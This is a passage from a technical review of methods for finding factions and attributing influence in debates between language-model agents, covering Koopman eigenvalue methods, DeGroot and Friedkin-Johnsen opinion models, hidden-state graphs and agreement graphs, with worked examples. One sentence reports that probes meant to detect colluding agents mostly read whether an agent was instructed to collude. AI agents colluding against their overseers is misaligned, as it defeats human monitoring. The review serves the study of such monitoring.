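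The procedure takes the factions from whichever of the slowest few patterns has scores that divide most clearly into two groups. This may be the second slowest pattern, in which case the threshold on |λ2| applies to a different pattern from the one that defines the factions. Checking the selected pattern's eigenvalue separately would fix this.

Khan and Dey also assumed the threshold of 0.9, which they say future theory might derive. Their question-answering task was the only test in which agents chose among answers and a majority decided. Its |λ2| was 0.881, below the threshold, so the method yields a deadline for it but no factions. The experiment on factions had no answers or votes. Khan and Dey have therefore not yet shown the method attributing a vote to a faction, even in simulation.

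The upper limit of 0.985 creates a different problem because it excludes permanent splits. Subtracting the mean removes the group's common position, but a permanent split would remain, with an eigenvalue of 1. The procedure would discard it along with the conserved quantities and take the next eigenvalue as |λ2|. If that were 0.7, the procedure would report "no metastable structure" for a group that will never agree. The rule also discards splits that outlast nearly any real debate, since disagreement with an eigenvalue of 0.985 takes 46 rounds to halve.

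Khan and Dey came close to this case when they raised β to 6. The estimated |λ2| was 0.983, just under the limit, which corresponds to a deadline of 175 rounds, but none of the test runs converged within 200. They concluded that the procedure should not give a deadline when the estimate is so close to the limit, and say they have changed their released code accordingly. How wide the excluded range should be remains an open question.

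### Too few rounds and too many numbers

The method is designed to find splits that last much longer than recorded debates do. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses three rounds of answers, which gives two transitions per debate. In a pilot with three agents and 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that unanimous agreement rose sharply at first and had largely levelled off by round 4.

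A mode with a factor of 0.9 keeps 81% of its size after two transitions and 59% after five, while one with a factor of 0.881 keeps 78% and 53%. To apply the threshold, an analyst must tell these apart in debates where agents also change their answers at random. The threshold also doesn't account for the length of the debate. A split that halves over a five-round debate has a factor of 0.87, so the procedure ignores it, even though half the original disagreement remains when the agents vote.

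The embeddings make estimation harder still. With 384 numbers per message, a common size, five agents produce 1,920 coordinates per round. Ten debates with five transitions each provide 50 examples of how these coordinates change. Predicting the next value of one coordinate from all the current ones requires estimating 1,920 coefficients from 50 equations. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the penalty in the ridge regression selects one with small values. Dey and Marchetti, by comparison, fitted 63 observables to 400 runs of 120 steps, or 48,000 transitions.

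Khan and Dey are more optimistic. They report that about ten short traces are enough to estimate |λ2| to within a few hundredths. They tested this in a simulated group of 16 agents, comparing each estimate with one from 500 traces made by the same procedure. This comparison shows how much the estimate varies between samples, but it would not reveal an error shared by both estimates, such as one caused by a poor choice of observables. The error also shrank slowly with more data, in proportion to M^−0.36, where M is the number of debates, so halving it takes about seven times as many debates.

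Reducing each message to a single number avoids the long embeddings but doesn't solve the problem. The five-agent trace has three rounds, so it has two transitions. If the analyst uses only the five centred votes as observables and makes the ridge penalty negligible, the largest eigenvalue is 0.5. The slow mode puts A on one side and B, C, D and E on the other. According to this fit, A's isolation will halve every round, so the procedure would find no lasting split.

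Yet A never changed its vote. The 0.5 arises because A and B agreed in rounds 0 and 1, so the trace doesn't show what happens after they disagree. The regression fills this gap by assuming that the difference between them has no effect on the next round. A rule under which A never changes its vote fits the three rounds equally well and has an eigenvalue of 1. Under either rule, the slow mode identifies the agent that resisted the decision but gives little information about D and E, who may have brought it about.

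Pooling many debates would supply the missing examples, but only if the same rule applies in all of them. Khan and Dey's planted factions depend partly on a communication graph that keeps the two sides apart. Five copies of one model that all read one another have no such fixed division. Agent A might be in the minority on one question and agent C on the next, so a fit to both debates could average out the factions in each. Pooling makes more sense when agents have lasting differences, such as distinct roles, sources or underlying models.

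### Eigenvalues that correspond to nothing

Even with plenty of data, a finite matrix can produce eigenvalues that the Koopman operator doesn't have. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke, 2022) describes this problem, called spectral pollution, as well known. It arises because the chosen observables usually don't capture everything that affects their own later values. The matrix omits the rest, which can distort its eigenvalues or create new ones. The matrix can also miss some of the operator's eigenvalues, which *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (2025) calls spectral invisibility.

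Adding observables does not reliably solve the problem. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) explains that false eigenvalues can continue to accumulate as the matrix grows. When Dey and Marchetti expanded their dictionary from 63 to 138 observables, a false eigenvalue of 0.99864 appeared. The deadline at a tolerance of 0.01 jumped from 117 rounds to 3,393, although the simulated robots agreed within 100 rounds. A rise in the condition number of the eigenvectors from 168 to 1,168 gave warning of the problem. This number measures how far small errors in the matrix can shift its eigenvalues. Dey and Marchetti recommend using the largest dictionary reached before it jumps.

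Khan and Dey's upper limit would have removed that eigenvalue. But a false eigenvalue of 0.95 would fall between the 0.9 threshold and the limit, so the procedure would report two factions.

To remedy this, Colbrook and colleagues check each eigenvalue against the data. The analyst takes the observable that supposedly shrinks by a factor λ, compares its value after each transition with λ times its value before, and divides the typical discrepancy by the observable's typical size. If the result, called the residual, is large, the analyst discards the eigenvalue.

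With too little data, however, the check always succeeds. Colbrook (2024), in *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, points out that when there are fewer transitions than observables, a naive calculation makes the residuals vanish. The five-agent trace has this problem. With votes scored as 1 and −1, the observable for the eigenvalue 0.5 is A + B + 2C − 2D − 2E. Its values in the three rounds are 8, 4 and 2, halving exactly each time, so the residual is zero. The next value should then be 1, but this observable is even for any combination of votes. The apparent law comes from fitting several coefficients to two transitions.

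One solution is to fit the matrix to some debates and calculate the residuals on others. This leaves even fewer transitions for the fit, 25 if an analyst divides ten five-round debates equally. Colbrook proposes using all the data for both steps, with the regression posed in a different form whose error is not automatically zero when observables outnumber transitions.

A small residual is also less reassuring in a long debate. *Beyond expectations* (2023), which extends residual checks to random systems, notes that the error can grow in proportion to the number of steps. With a residual of 0.01, the error after 24 rounds could be about 0.24 times the observable's original size, well above the 0.05 tolerance in Khan and Dey's deadline. Language-model agents' answers vary from run to run, so even a real pattern in the expected values would leave a residual when the analyst checks it against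 individual debates.

### Work since August 2026

No one appears to have published a test of this method on recorded debates between language models. Dey and Marchetti's follow-up uses simulated robots. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) applies a related technique to changes from layer to layer inside a single language model. *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations* (2026) leaves randomness and interacting agents to future work.

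*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) had already tested a different approach on real models, for the narrower problem of when to stop a debate. Its rule scores the level of consensus after each round and stops the debate once the evidence for or against agreement is strong enough, but it doesn't identify factions. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google debated 200 school mathematics problems and 200 questions from a broad multiple-choice exam. The rule saved computation on the mathematics problems, but the result on the exam questions was negative.

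Khan and Dey say the next step for their method is to apply it to recorded debates. They expect the simple dictionary to be insufficient when several answers compete or agents go back and forth, and suggest learning the observables from data instead. But a learned dictionary would need training data, and each recorded debate supplies only a few transitions.

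## Testing whether real debates follow the assumed dynamics

Several researchers have compared debates between language models with older, simpler rules for how opinions change than the Koopman method. These rules predict how fast disagreement fades, which the slow mode describes, and where the group ends up, which determines how much each agent's starting view counted. In some experiments, disagreement between language-model agents faded at the predicted speed, but the group did not end up where the rules predicted.

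### Two rules for changing an opinion

Morris DeGroot proposed the simpler rule in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours'. The weights are never negative, add up to 1 and stay the same in every round. In a well-connected group, everyone converges on a weighted average of the starting opinions. An agent's influence is its weight in that final average. It can be calculated by multiplying the weight each agent gives it by that agent's own influence and adding up the results, so an agent gains more influence when influential agents give it weight.

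Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model adds a permanent pull towards the agent's starting view. In the version used by Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, the rule is

new opinion = γ × starting opinion + (1 − γ)α × previous opinion + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × weighted average of peers' opinions.

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, and α determines how the agent divides the remaining weight between its previous opinion and its peers' opinions. If γ is zero for every agent, this is the DeGroot model. If some agents are stubborn, the group can settle into lasting disagreement.

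### Fitting one agent by hand

Suppose the agents in the five-agent example also state how likely the claim is to deserve approval, and vote to approve it if the figure is above 50%. These invented numbers produce the same votes as before.

| Agent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 72% | 67% |
| B | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| C | 80% | 48% | 42% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| E | 10% | 10% | 10% |
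| Average of C's peers | 40% | 36.5% | 33.5% |

To keep the calculation short, we assume C gives its four peers equal weight. In round 1, C's previous opinion is also its starting opinion, so the rule mixes C's 80 with its peers' 40. C moved 32 points across that 40-point gap, so its weight on peers is 0.8.

That leaves a weight of 0.2 to divide between C's starting opinion of 80 and its round-1 opinion of 48. In round 2, the peers contribute 0.8 × 36.5 = 29.2, so C's own two opinions must contribute the other 12.8. If x is C's stubbornness, the weight on its starting opinion, then 80x + 48(0.2 − x) = 12.8, so x = 0.1.

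The fit is exact only because the rule has as many unknowns as changes of opinion to explain, two of each. If C had said 45% in round 2, the rule would have fitted just as well, with a stubbornness of 0.19. Letting C weigh its peers unequally would raise the unknowns to five.

### From weights to an attribution

The same calculation gives A a stubbornness of 0.41 and a weight of 0.2 on its peers, and B a stubbornness of 0.1 and a weight of 0.4. D and E never moved, so their weight on peers is zero. The next step is to work out where the group would end up if the debate continued indefinitely under these rules.

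Bause and colleagues give the general formula, M = (I − H)⁻¹Γ. Γ contains the agents' stubbornness, and H contains the weights they put on their own previous opinions and on their peers. Each row of M shows how much each starting opinion contributes to one agent's final opinion. Averaging the rows gives each agent's influence on the group.

When each of n agents weighs its peers equally, the formula simplifies, and an agent's influence is proportional to γ / (γ + pn/(n − 1)), where p is its weight on peers. This is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8 × 1.25) = 0.09 for C and 1 for D and E. Dividing each agent's value by the total of 2.88 gives the long-run shares in the table.

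| Agent | Long-run influence on the group | Share in C's round-2 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21.6% | 20% |
| B | 5.8% | 15% |
| C | 3.2% | 15% |
| D | 34.7% | 25% |
| E | 34.7% | 25% |

A faction's influence is the sum of its members' shares, so D and E together have 69%. These shares assume an endless debate, but the vote took place after two rounds. The last column therefore gives C's opinion at the vote in terms of the starting opinions, found by substituting the round 1 formulas into the round 2 formula. D and E's starting opinions account for half of C's opinion at the vote.

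These shares measure how strongly each agent influenced the others, whether or not that influence favoured the decision. A's share of 21.6% is influence towards approval.

The shares also can't be used to tell apart agents that state the same numbers. D and E both said 10% in every round, so the fit would be equally good if the other agents listened only to D or only to E. D's long-run influence could be anything from 20% to 49%. The equal split in the table comes from assuming equal weights, not from the debate.

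### The right speed and the wrong destination

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) compared the DeGroot model with discussions among 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents over 80 rounds. The agents discussed topics such as bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia, and each began with an assigned stance (for, neutral or against). Another model scored each message's stance, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

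Disagreement faded much as the DeGroot model predicts. Across 50 discussions about bitcoin, the standard deviation of the agents' scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, closely following an exponential curve (R² = 0.965). Under this model, disagreement should halve about every ln 2 / (−ln |λ2|) rounds, where λ2 is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of listening weights. In 110 experiments with different networks and weights, the measured halving times closely matched this formula.

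The final opinions differed from the forecast by 0.32 on average. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing. In 150 discussions that began with a large majority on one side, agents that started in favour of bitcoin could still turn against it, while those that started against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the bias was in favour. An analyst who used DeGroot weights to explain these outcomes would have attributed them to agents' starting opinions, when they depended mostly on the topic.

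Even the match in speed calls for some caution, because the researchers told each agent in its prompt what weight to give its own previous opinion, typically 60% or 80%, and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. When they left out the self-weights, the final disagreement doubled from 0.083 to 0.165. In most debates, agents get no such instructions, so an analyst has to estimate the weights from the same few rounds that the model is supposed to explain.

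### Whether stubbornness repairs the model

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that the Friedkin-Johnsen model fits debates between language-model agents, but DeGroot's model does not. They report a close fit across several language-model families and tasks, both when all agents read one another's messages and when every message passes through a central agent. They consider the Friedkin-Johnsen model's pull towards starting beliefs especially important for language models, because their instructions stay fixed throughout a debate.

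Bause and colleagues go further and write that "simple linear dynamics suffice to capture LLM deliberation". They ran five agents for five rounds on 300 exam questions, 300 questions about social stereotypes and 100 commonsense questions, using three language models. Every agent read all the others and stated a probability for each possible answer. The fitted linear model had an average squared error of 0.00198, or a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points.

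That is a close fit, but Bause and colleagues estimated new parameters for every question. Each agent has five parameters: its stubbornness, its weight on its previous opinion, and three that divide the remaining weight among its four peers. The stereotype questions have three possible answers, so five rounds provide at most ten independent numbers per agent for estimating these parameters. Many agents may also have barely changed their opinions, since their averaged starting beliefs already gave the right answer to about nine in ten of these questions. Bause and colleagues do not report how well the model predicts debates it was not fitted to, or how large the error would be if it assumed that opinions never changed.

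Attribution is also harder because the agents consistently reached consensus by the last round. Bause and colleagues call this unexpected, because the model produces consensus only under specific conditions, such as little or no stubbornness. If every agent's stubbornness is close to zero, influence depends on the relative sizes of very small numbers. An agent with a stubbornness of 0.02 then has about twice the influence of an otherwise identical agent with 0.01, although the two would behave almost identically. Bause and colleagues excluded the influence weights for 4% of the successful fits because the calculation was too unstable.

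### Updates that no average can produce

Both models require an agent's new opinion to lie within the range of the opinions it averages. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this on eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. He presented a probability for a claim as if the model had already given it, showed the model a peer's probability, and asked for an updated one. He calculated the expected answer from the probabilities the model assigned to each digit or number, rather than sampling an answer. He took 73,080 measurements, including controls without a peer, on 45 true, false and uncertain claims.

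Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the updates fell outside the range between the two probabilities. Much of this was drift, since the models also changed their numbers when only asked to reconsider. Counting only updates that went against the drift, the rate was 38% for the smallest model and 3.7% to 12.7% for the other seven. In cases of clear disagreement, 4.7% to 24.2% of updates moved away from the peer. An agent that says 50%, hears 80% and then says 44% has given its peer a weight of −0.2, which neither of the assumed dynamics allows.

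Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds. The gap between the most extreme opinions widened in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds, which can't happen under DeGroot averaging. Dhayalkar describes DeGroot's predictions for a single round as reasonable, but they could lead to the wrong final opinions. When Qwen2.5-3B agents discussed a false claim, their belief in it fell while the DeGroot forecast rose. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the DeGroot model because Dhayalkar fixed the weight on the peer at 0.5 instead of fitting it to each language model. He did not fit the Friedkin-Johnsen model either.

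The title of Dhayalkar's paper claims more than its experiments show. In simulations of 10,000 agents using the measured updates, the network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average opinion. But classical theory uses connectivity mainly to predict how quickly agents agree. Under that theory, the final average doesn't depend on connectivity when the listening weights balance, so that every agent is heard as much as every other. Dhayalkar's result therefore doesn't contradict Yazici and colleagues' finding about halving times. The two papers also use λ2 for different quantities. A larger value means a better-connected network and faster agreement in Dhayalkar's paper, but slower agreement in Yazici and colleagues'.

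### Majorities that grow stronger

Averaging also poorly describes agents that choose between separate options, as voters do. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied such choices using meaningless five-letter labels. Each group had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard, and began with a memory filled with its model's own label. In each step, one randomly chosen agent said a label and another added it to its memory.

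In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. The labels were meaningless, so better knowledge or arguments cannot explain this. When three models of similar size from different families competed, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to an even split.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute the pattern to amplification, in which an agent says the most common label in its memory more often than that label's share would predict. Larger models amplify more. In an averaging model, a 60% majority has 60% of the influence. Amplification gives it more than that, and its influence increases as the majority grows, so no fixed set of influence weights describes the whole process. The paper's nonlinear rule predicted round-to-round changes for one model family with a correlation of 0.65, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The task had no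 free text, so the results show how influence can arise without arguments but not how much arguments add.

Agreement may not last, either. Saab and Abdallah (2026) ran a similar game with groups of ten identical agents in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*. When agents had no record of earlier rounds, none of 45 runs ended in consensus. With such a record, every group agreed at some point. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B agents still agreed at the end of all 18 of their runs, but Qwen2.5-14B agents did so in only 6 of 18. In the other 12, disagreement faded and then returned, which a single decay factor cannot describe.

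### Why the results conflict

The biggest difference between the experiments is probably where the starting opinions came from. Bause and colleagues let the agents form their own, so those opinions already reflected any bias the model had from training. Yazici and colleagues assigned stances, and Dhayalkar gave the agents numbers to start from. When an agent starts from a position its model wouldn't normally produce, it may drift back towards the model's usual view, and its peers' influence can't explain that change.

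*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a separate bias term to the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which does not capture biases that are independent of the starting opinions. Without this term, the bias may appear in the fit as stubbornness in the agents that already hold the favoured view. An analyst should therefore be most suspicious of influence weights when the debate's designer has told agents which side to take.

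Results also depend on how researchers record opinions. Bause and colleagues' agents stated their probabilities, while Yazici and colleagues inferred opinions from text. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that expressing a numerical belief in words and reading it back distorts it differently for each model. GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude exaggerated mainly the negative ones. Such distortions can be mistaken for persuasion or drift. Wording also affects the agents who receive it. In Dhayalkar's simulations with Qwen2.5-3B, the final average belief was 0.30 when peers sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure, even though the peers gave the same numbers in both cases.

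Language models also differ in how closely they follow the equations. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents followed both rules closely, Qwen2.5 agents came next, and Mistral Large agents fitted worst. However, the prompt in the Friedkin-Johnsen condition explicitly allowed agents to take their initial beliefs into account, which may have encouraged the anchoring that the Friedkin-Johnsen model assumes.

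### Predicting debates the model has not seen

Since the results vary so much, an analyst has to test the rule on the system in question. The simplest baseline is to predict that no agent will change its answer. This can be hard to beat, because many agents do keep their answers and because the average belief isn't expected to change under Choi and colleagues' model of debate.

The five-agent example illustrates the comparison. The change from round 0 to round 1 is enough to fit a DeGroot rule with equal weights on peers. For round 2, the fitted rule predicts 63.7%, 46.4% and 38.8% for A, B and C, who actually said 67%, 47% and 42%. Its squared errors add up to 21.5, compared with 110 for predicting that everyone repeats their round-1 opinion, so the rule removes about 80% of the error. We can conclude little from this fit, because the numbers were chosen to follow such a rule. We can't test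 the Friedkin-Johnsen model even this way, because fitting it requires the changes in both rounds and leaves none to predict.

The analyst should hold back whole debates, not just the final rounds. In every round, the agents state a probability for each answer in the same format. The analyst fits one set of weights to some of the debates, then uses only the round-0 opinions in the other debates to predict all their later rounds. If weights differ between questions, as Bause and colleagues found, weights that work for one question may fail on another. In that case, the analyst can run the question at issue several times, fit the weights to some of the runs and predict the rest.

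A third forecast helps to separate influence from bias. It assumes that each agent drifts as it does when it reconsiders without seeing its peers. If this forecast is as accurate as the fitted rule, the debates provide no support for the influence weights, no matter how much more accurate the rule is than the forecast that nobody moves.

Scoring the decisions separately is also useful, especially the reversals, where the round-0 majority loses. A forecast that nobody changes position always predicts that this majority will win, so it can be right about most debates while missing every reversal. If the fitted rule misses them too, its weights can't explain why the group changed its mind. If the rule predicts how quickly disagreement fades but not which side wins, the analyst can use it to decide how many rounds to run, but not to say whose view prevailed. Even a rule that predicts both only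 describes a pattern, so it can't replace rerunning the debate after changing a faction.

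## Finding factions from internal states and contact records

The slow mode and the averaging models assume a rule for how opinions change between rounds, but an analyst can also look for factions without one. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) compares the numbers inside the agents' neural networks. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) uses only a log of who contacted whom and how each agent then voted. Both methods produce a graph of the agents, which the analyst divides into groups.

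### What one agent's state reveals about another's

A network's hidden state is a list of numbers that it computes on the way from its input to its output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a number in agent W's hidden state is high half the time and low half the time, and so is a number in agent X's. If the two always match, knowing one is enough to know the other, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 80% of the time, it is 0.28 bits, and if they match half the time, as unrelated numbers would, it is zero.

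Berg and colleagues record every agent's hidden state on many samples, such as 150 rounds of a game. They sort each neuron's values into eight bins and estimate the mutual information between randomly chosen neurons from two agents. The average of these estimates becomes the weight of the edge between the two agents.

Small samples inflate these estimates. With eight bins and 150 samples, two unrelated neurons can show about (8 − 1)² / (2 × 150) = 0.16 nats of mutual information by chance (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Berg and colleagues describe no correction for this. The inflation affects all pairs similarly, so it shouldn't create factions, but it makes real differences between pairs look smaller.

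### Cutting the graph at its weakest point

Suppose there are four agents, W, X, Y and Z. The edges W–X and Y–Z have a weight of 1, and the other four edges have a weight of 0.2. W and X clearly form one faction and Y and Z the other, but the procedure needs a rule that also works in less obvious cases.

The division that cuts the least edge weight tends to separate a single weakly connected agent from the rest. Berg and colleagues therefore use the normalized cut, which divides the cut weight by each side's total connections and adds the two results. An agent's total connections are the sum of its edge weights, here 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

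| Division | Weight cut | Normalized cut |
|---|---|---|
| W, X against Y, Z | 0.8 | 0.8/2.8 + 0.8/2.8 = 0.571 |
| W against X, Y, Z | 1.4 | 1.4/1.4 + 1.4/4.2 = 1.333 |
| W, Y against X, Z | 2.4 | 2.4/2.8 + 2.4/2.8 = 1.714 |

With five agents there are only 15 ways to divide the group in two, so an analyst can check them all. For large groups, spectral methods find an approximate answer faster. If M is the table of edge weights and D is a diagonal matrix of the agents' total connections, the normalized Laplacian is

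L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2).

The graph Laplacian's smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue is the Fiedler vector, and the signs of its entries divide the agents into two groups.

In the example, every agent's total is 1.4, so L is I − M/1.4. Multiplying M by the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 for W, 0.6 for X, and −0.6 for Y and Z. The vector is therefore an eigenvector of L with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6/1.4 = 0.571. The other two nonzero eigenvalues are both 1.714, so this is the Fiedler vector, and its signs group W with X and Y with Z.

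Two numbers measure how clear the division is. The share of all mutual information that crosses the cut is 0.8/2.8 = 0.286. The within-to-across ratio, which is the average weight inside the groups divided by the average weight between them, is 1/0.2 = 5.

The ratio matters because the procedure always returns two groups. If all six edges had a weight of 1, the ratio would be 1 and three eigenvalues would all equal 1.333. The software would still select a vector and report two sides, but the selection would be arbitrary. Berg and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from a division when the ratio is close to 1.

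### Twelve agents with planted groups

Berg and colleagues first tested the method on 12 agents, small networks that they trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding choices that turn out well). The agents formed three groups of four, each with two pairs. In every episode, each agent chose one of four actions. Its reward rose with the share of its group that chose the group's most common action, and it earned a bonus for choosing the same action as its partner.

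After 20,000 episodes, the first cut kept all three groups whole in four of five training runs and misplaced one agent in the fifth. The paper reports that dividing each side again recovered all six pairs in every run. This seems inconsistent with the fifth run, where the first cut should already have separated the misplaced agent from its partner.

In a second experiment, two agents from different groups swapped places after 10,000 of 25,000 episodes. The average reward dipped and then returned to its previous level, while the method found the new groups in all five runs. Berg and colleagues conclude that the method can detect a reorganization that behaviour doesn't reveal. But average reward is a coarse measure of behaviour. Counting which agents chose the same action would probably also have revealed the swap, because each agent had learned to coordinate with its new group.

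### False groups from shared inputs

Agents can have related hidden states without influencing one another if they receive the same input. To test for this, Berg and colleagues split 12 other agents into groups of four and trained each agent to imitate its group's fixed rule for choosing actions. The agents never exchanged messages, and no agent's training depended on what another did. When they received the same inputs, members of a group still chose the same action 98.4% of the time.

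Two standard clustering methods, applied to the agents' actions, recovered the three groups perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.00 (chance would give 0). When Berg and colleagues gave each agent its own random inputs, the hidden-state method's within-to-across ratio was 1.01, and its index fell to 0.22. If that index comes from a single two-way split, it could not have exceeded 0.52, because two groups can't fully match three. The ratio is therefore clearer evidence that the method found nothing. When all the agents received the same inputs, the three groups reappeared in the hidden states.

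The design guarantees this result, though Berg and colleagues take it as evidence that the method measures "genuine information-flow coupling" between agents. Each agent's hidden state depends only on its own input and its fixed weights, so if the inputs are independent, the hidden states must be too, whatever the agents learned during training. The 12 agents in the first experiment would also have shown no groups under this test, because they exchanged no messages either.

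In that first experiment, members of a group received the same group signal in their input, and partners shared a second signal. Shared input alone could therefore explain the groups the method found. It could also explain the swap if the two agents began to receive their new groups' signals when they changed places. The control is most useful as a warning about input, since the experiments don't show that the method detects influence between agents.

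This is a serious problem for debates, where all the agents answer the same question and usually read the same messages. An analyst can't give each debater a random input without ending the debate.

### Four names in one prompt

For the paper's test on a language model, Berg and colleagues used a single small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than separate agents. They gave it prompts about four people called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its hidden states at the four names as the four agents. They built each graph from 200 differently worded prompts, with names assigned to roles at random, and repeated every condition five times.

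The method recovered the teams in all five repetitions when the prompts described two teams, and produced that two-team division once when they described a single team. The graphs differed little, with within-to-across ratios of 1.086 for two teams and 1.004 for one, so it would be hard to choose a cut-off that works for other models. The method also found the teams when the prompts only described who worked with whom, and it found the new teams after the prompts announced a reassignment.

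Team labels affected the method's groupings more than described interactions did. In one condition, the prompts put Alice and Bob on one team and Carol and Dave on the other, but described Alice working closely with Carol while Bob and Dave worked alone. The method divided the four by team label in all five repetitions. When Berg and colleagues removed the labels, it grouped Alice with Carol and Bob with Dave every time.

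That last result is odd if the groups are meant to be coalitions, because Bob and Dave did nothing together. They had similar roles in the text, and a two-way division has to put each of them in one of the two groups. The method may therefore be grouping names that the text describes in similar ways, so two agents in the same group may have had no contact at all.

Berg and colleagues acknowledge that names in one prompt differ from interacting agents, and they leave groups of language models that exchange messages to future work. In a single prompt, the model can use earlier names directly when it computes the hidden states at later ones, whereas separate debaters can influence one another only through messages. A similar problem with inputs appears when the agents are separate. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that classifiers trained on the hidden states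 of agents that discuss and vote mostly detected whether an agent had been told to collude, rather than whether it had decided to.

### Who contacted whom, and who then agreed

Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide hidden states. Del Giudice and colleagues' method works without them, since it needs only each agent's vote and message recipients in every round.

The researchers built groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models. In one game the agents had to elect a leader, and in another they had to agree on which agents to remove. Every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The agents had a common goal and gained nothing by favouring their own family. The researchers told the agents nothing about one another's model families, told them the true families, or gave them family names shuffled so that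 every agent had a false one. They ran each configuration 50 times.

To build an agreement graph, the analyst checks, for each time one agent contacted another, whether the recipient's next vote matched the sender's current one. The weight of the edge between two agents is the number of matches in both directions. Louvain community detection then looks for groups with high modularity, which is the share of edge weight inside the groups minus the share expected if edges were placed at random but each agent kept the same total edge weight. It starts with each agent in its own group, moves agents between groups as long as modularity rises, then merges each group into a single node and repeats. Unlike a single Fiedler cut, it can find any number of groups.

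Del Giudice and colleagues used adjusted mutual information to compare these groups with the model families. This is another score on which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means a perfect match.

| What agents saw | Leader election | Removal game |
|---|---|---|
| No family names | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled names, compared with the names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
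| Shuffled names, compared with the true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The factions matched the names the agents saw, even when the names were false. Replacing the family names with colours also produced factions, so the effect doesn't depend on the models' reputations. Because only the labels changed, this is good evidence that the labels caused the factions, and much stronger evidence than a graph alone could provide.

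The labels also made the groups less accurate. In a third task, the agents elected a representative whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. With nine agents, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 81.8% without labels to 75.0% with true labels. But the graph in this task records votes for a representative, so its factions show whom the agents supported, not necessarily which answer they believed.

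As a second test, Del Giudice and colleagues divided the average rate of agreement between agents with the same label by the average rate between agents with different labels. They then shuffled the labels among the agents 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce an equally large ratio. They reported factions only if this test and the comparison of groups both succeeded across the 50 runs. The ratio counts a pair that never made contact as having an agreement rate of zero, so agents could raise it merely by preferring to write to others with the same label.

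### The agreement graph of the five-agent debate

In the debate between A, B, C, D and E, every agent reads all the others in every round, so the graph depends only on their votes. The edge between C and D, for example, has a weight of 3. D rejected the claim in rounds 0 and 1, and C's next vote matched both times. D's next vote didn't match C's approval in round 0, but it did match C's rejection in round 1.

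| Pair | Weight | Pair | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | B–D | 1 |
| A–C | 1 | B–E | 1 |
| A–D | 0 | C–D | 3 |
| A–E | 0 | C–E | 3 |
| B–C | 2 | D–E | 4 |

The division with the highest modularity puts A and B on one side and C, D and E on the other. It keeps 13 of the 18 units of weight (72%) inside the groups, compared with an expected 58%. The slow mode, fitted to the same votes, had put A alone against everyone else. An analyst who used only one method might report its factions more confidently than the trace justifies.

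The strongest edge joins D and E, which always rejected the claim. The graph would be the same whether they supported each other or reached the same view separately and ignored each other, because it links agents that agree after contact even if they already agreed before it. It therefore measures shared positions better than it measures persuasion.

A single debate of this size is also too small for the shuffling test. Suppose the analyst suspects that A and B form a faction because they run on the same model. Five agents form only ten pairs, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance about one time in ten. The analyst needs more debates with the same agents, and a reason for suspecting A and B that doesn't come from the votes being tested.

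### Groups without factions

Agents may reason so similarly that they can't be meaningfully divided into factions. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, calls this representational collapse. He gave three copies of Qwen2.5-14B different roles (a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert) and asked them 100 school mathematics questions. He then embedded the reasoning each agent wrote before seeing the others' work.

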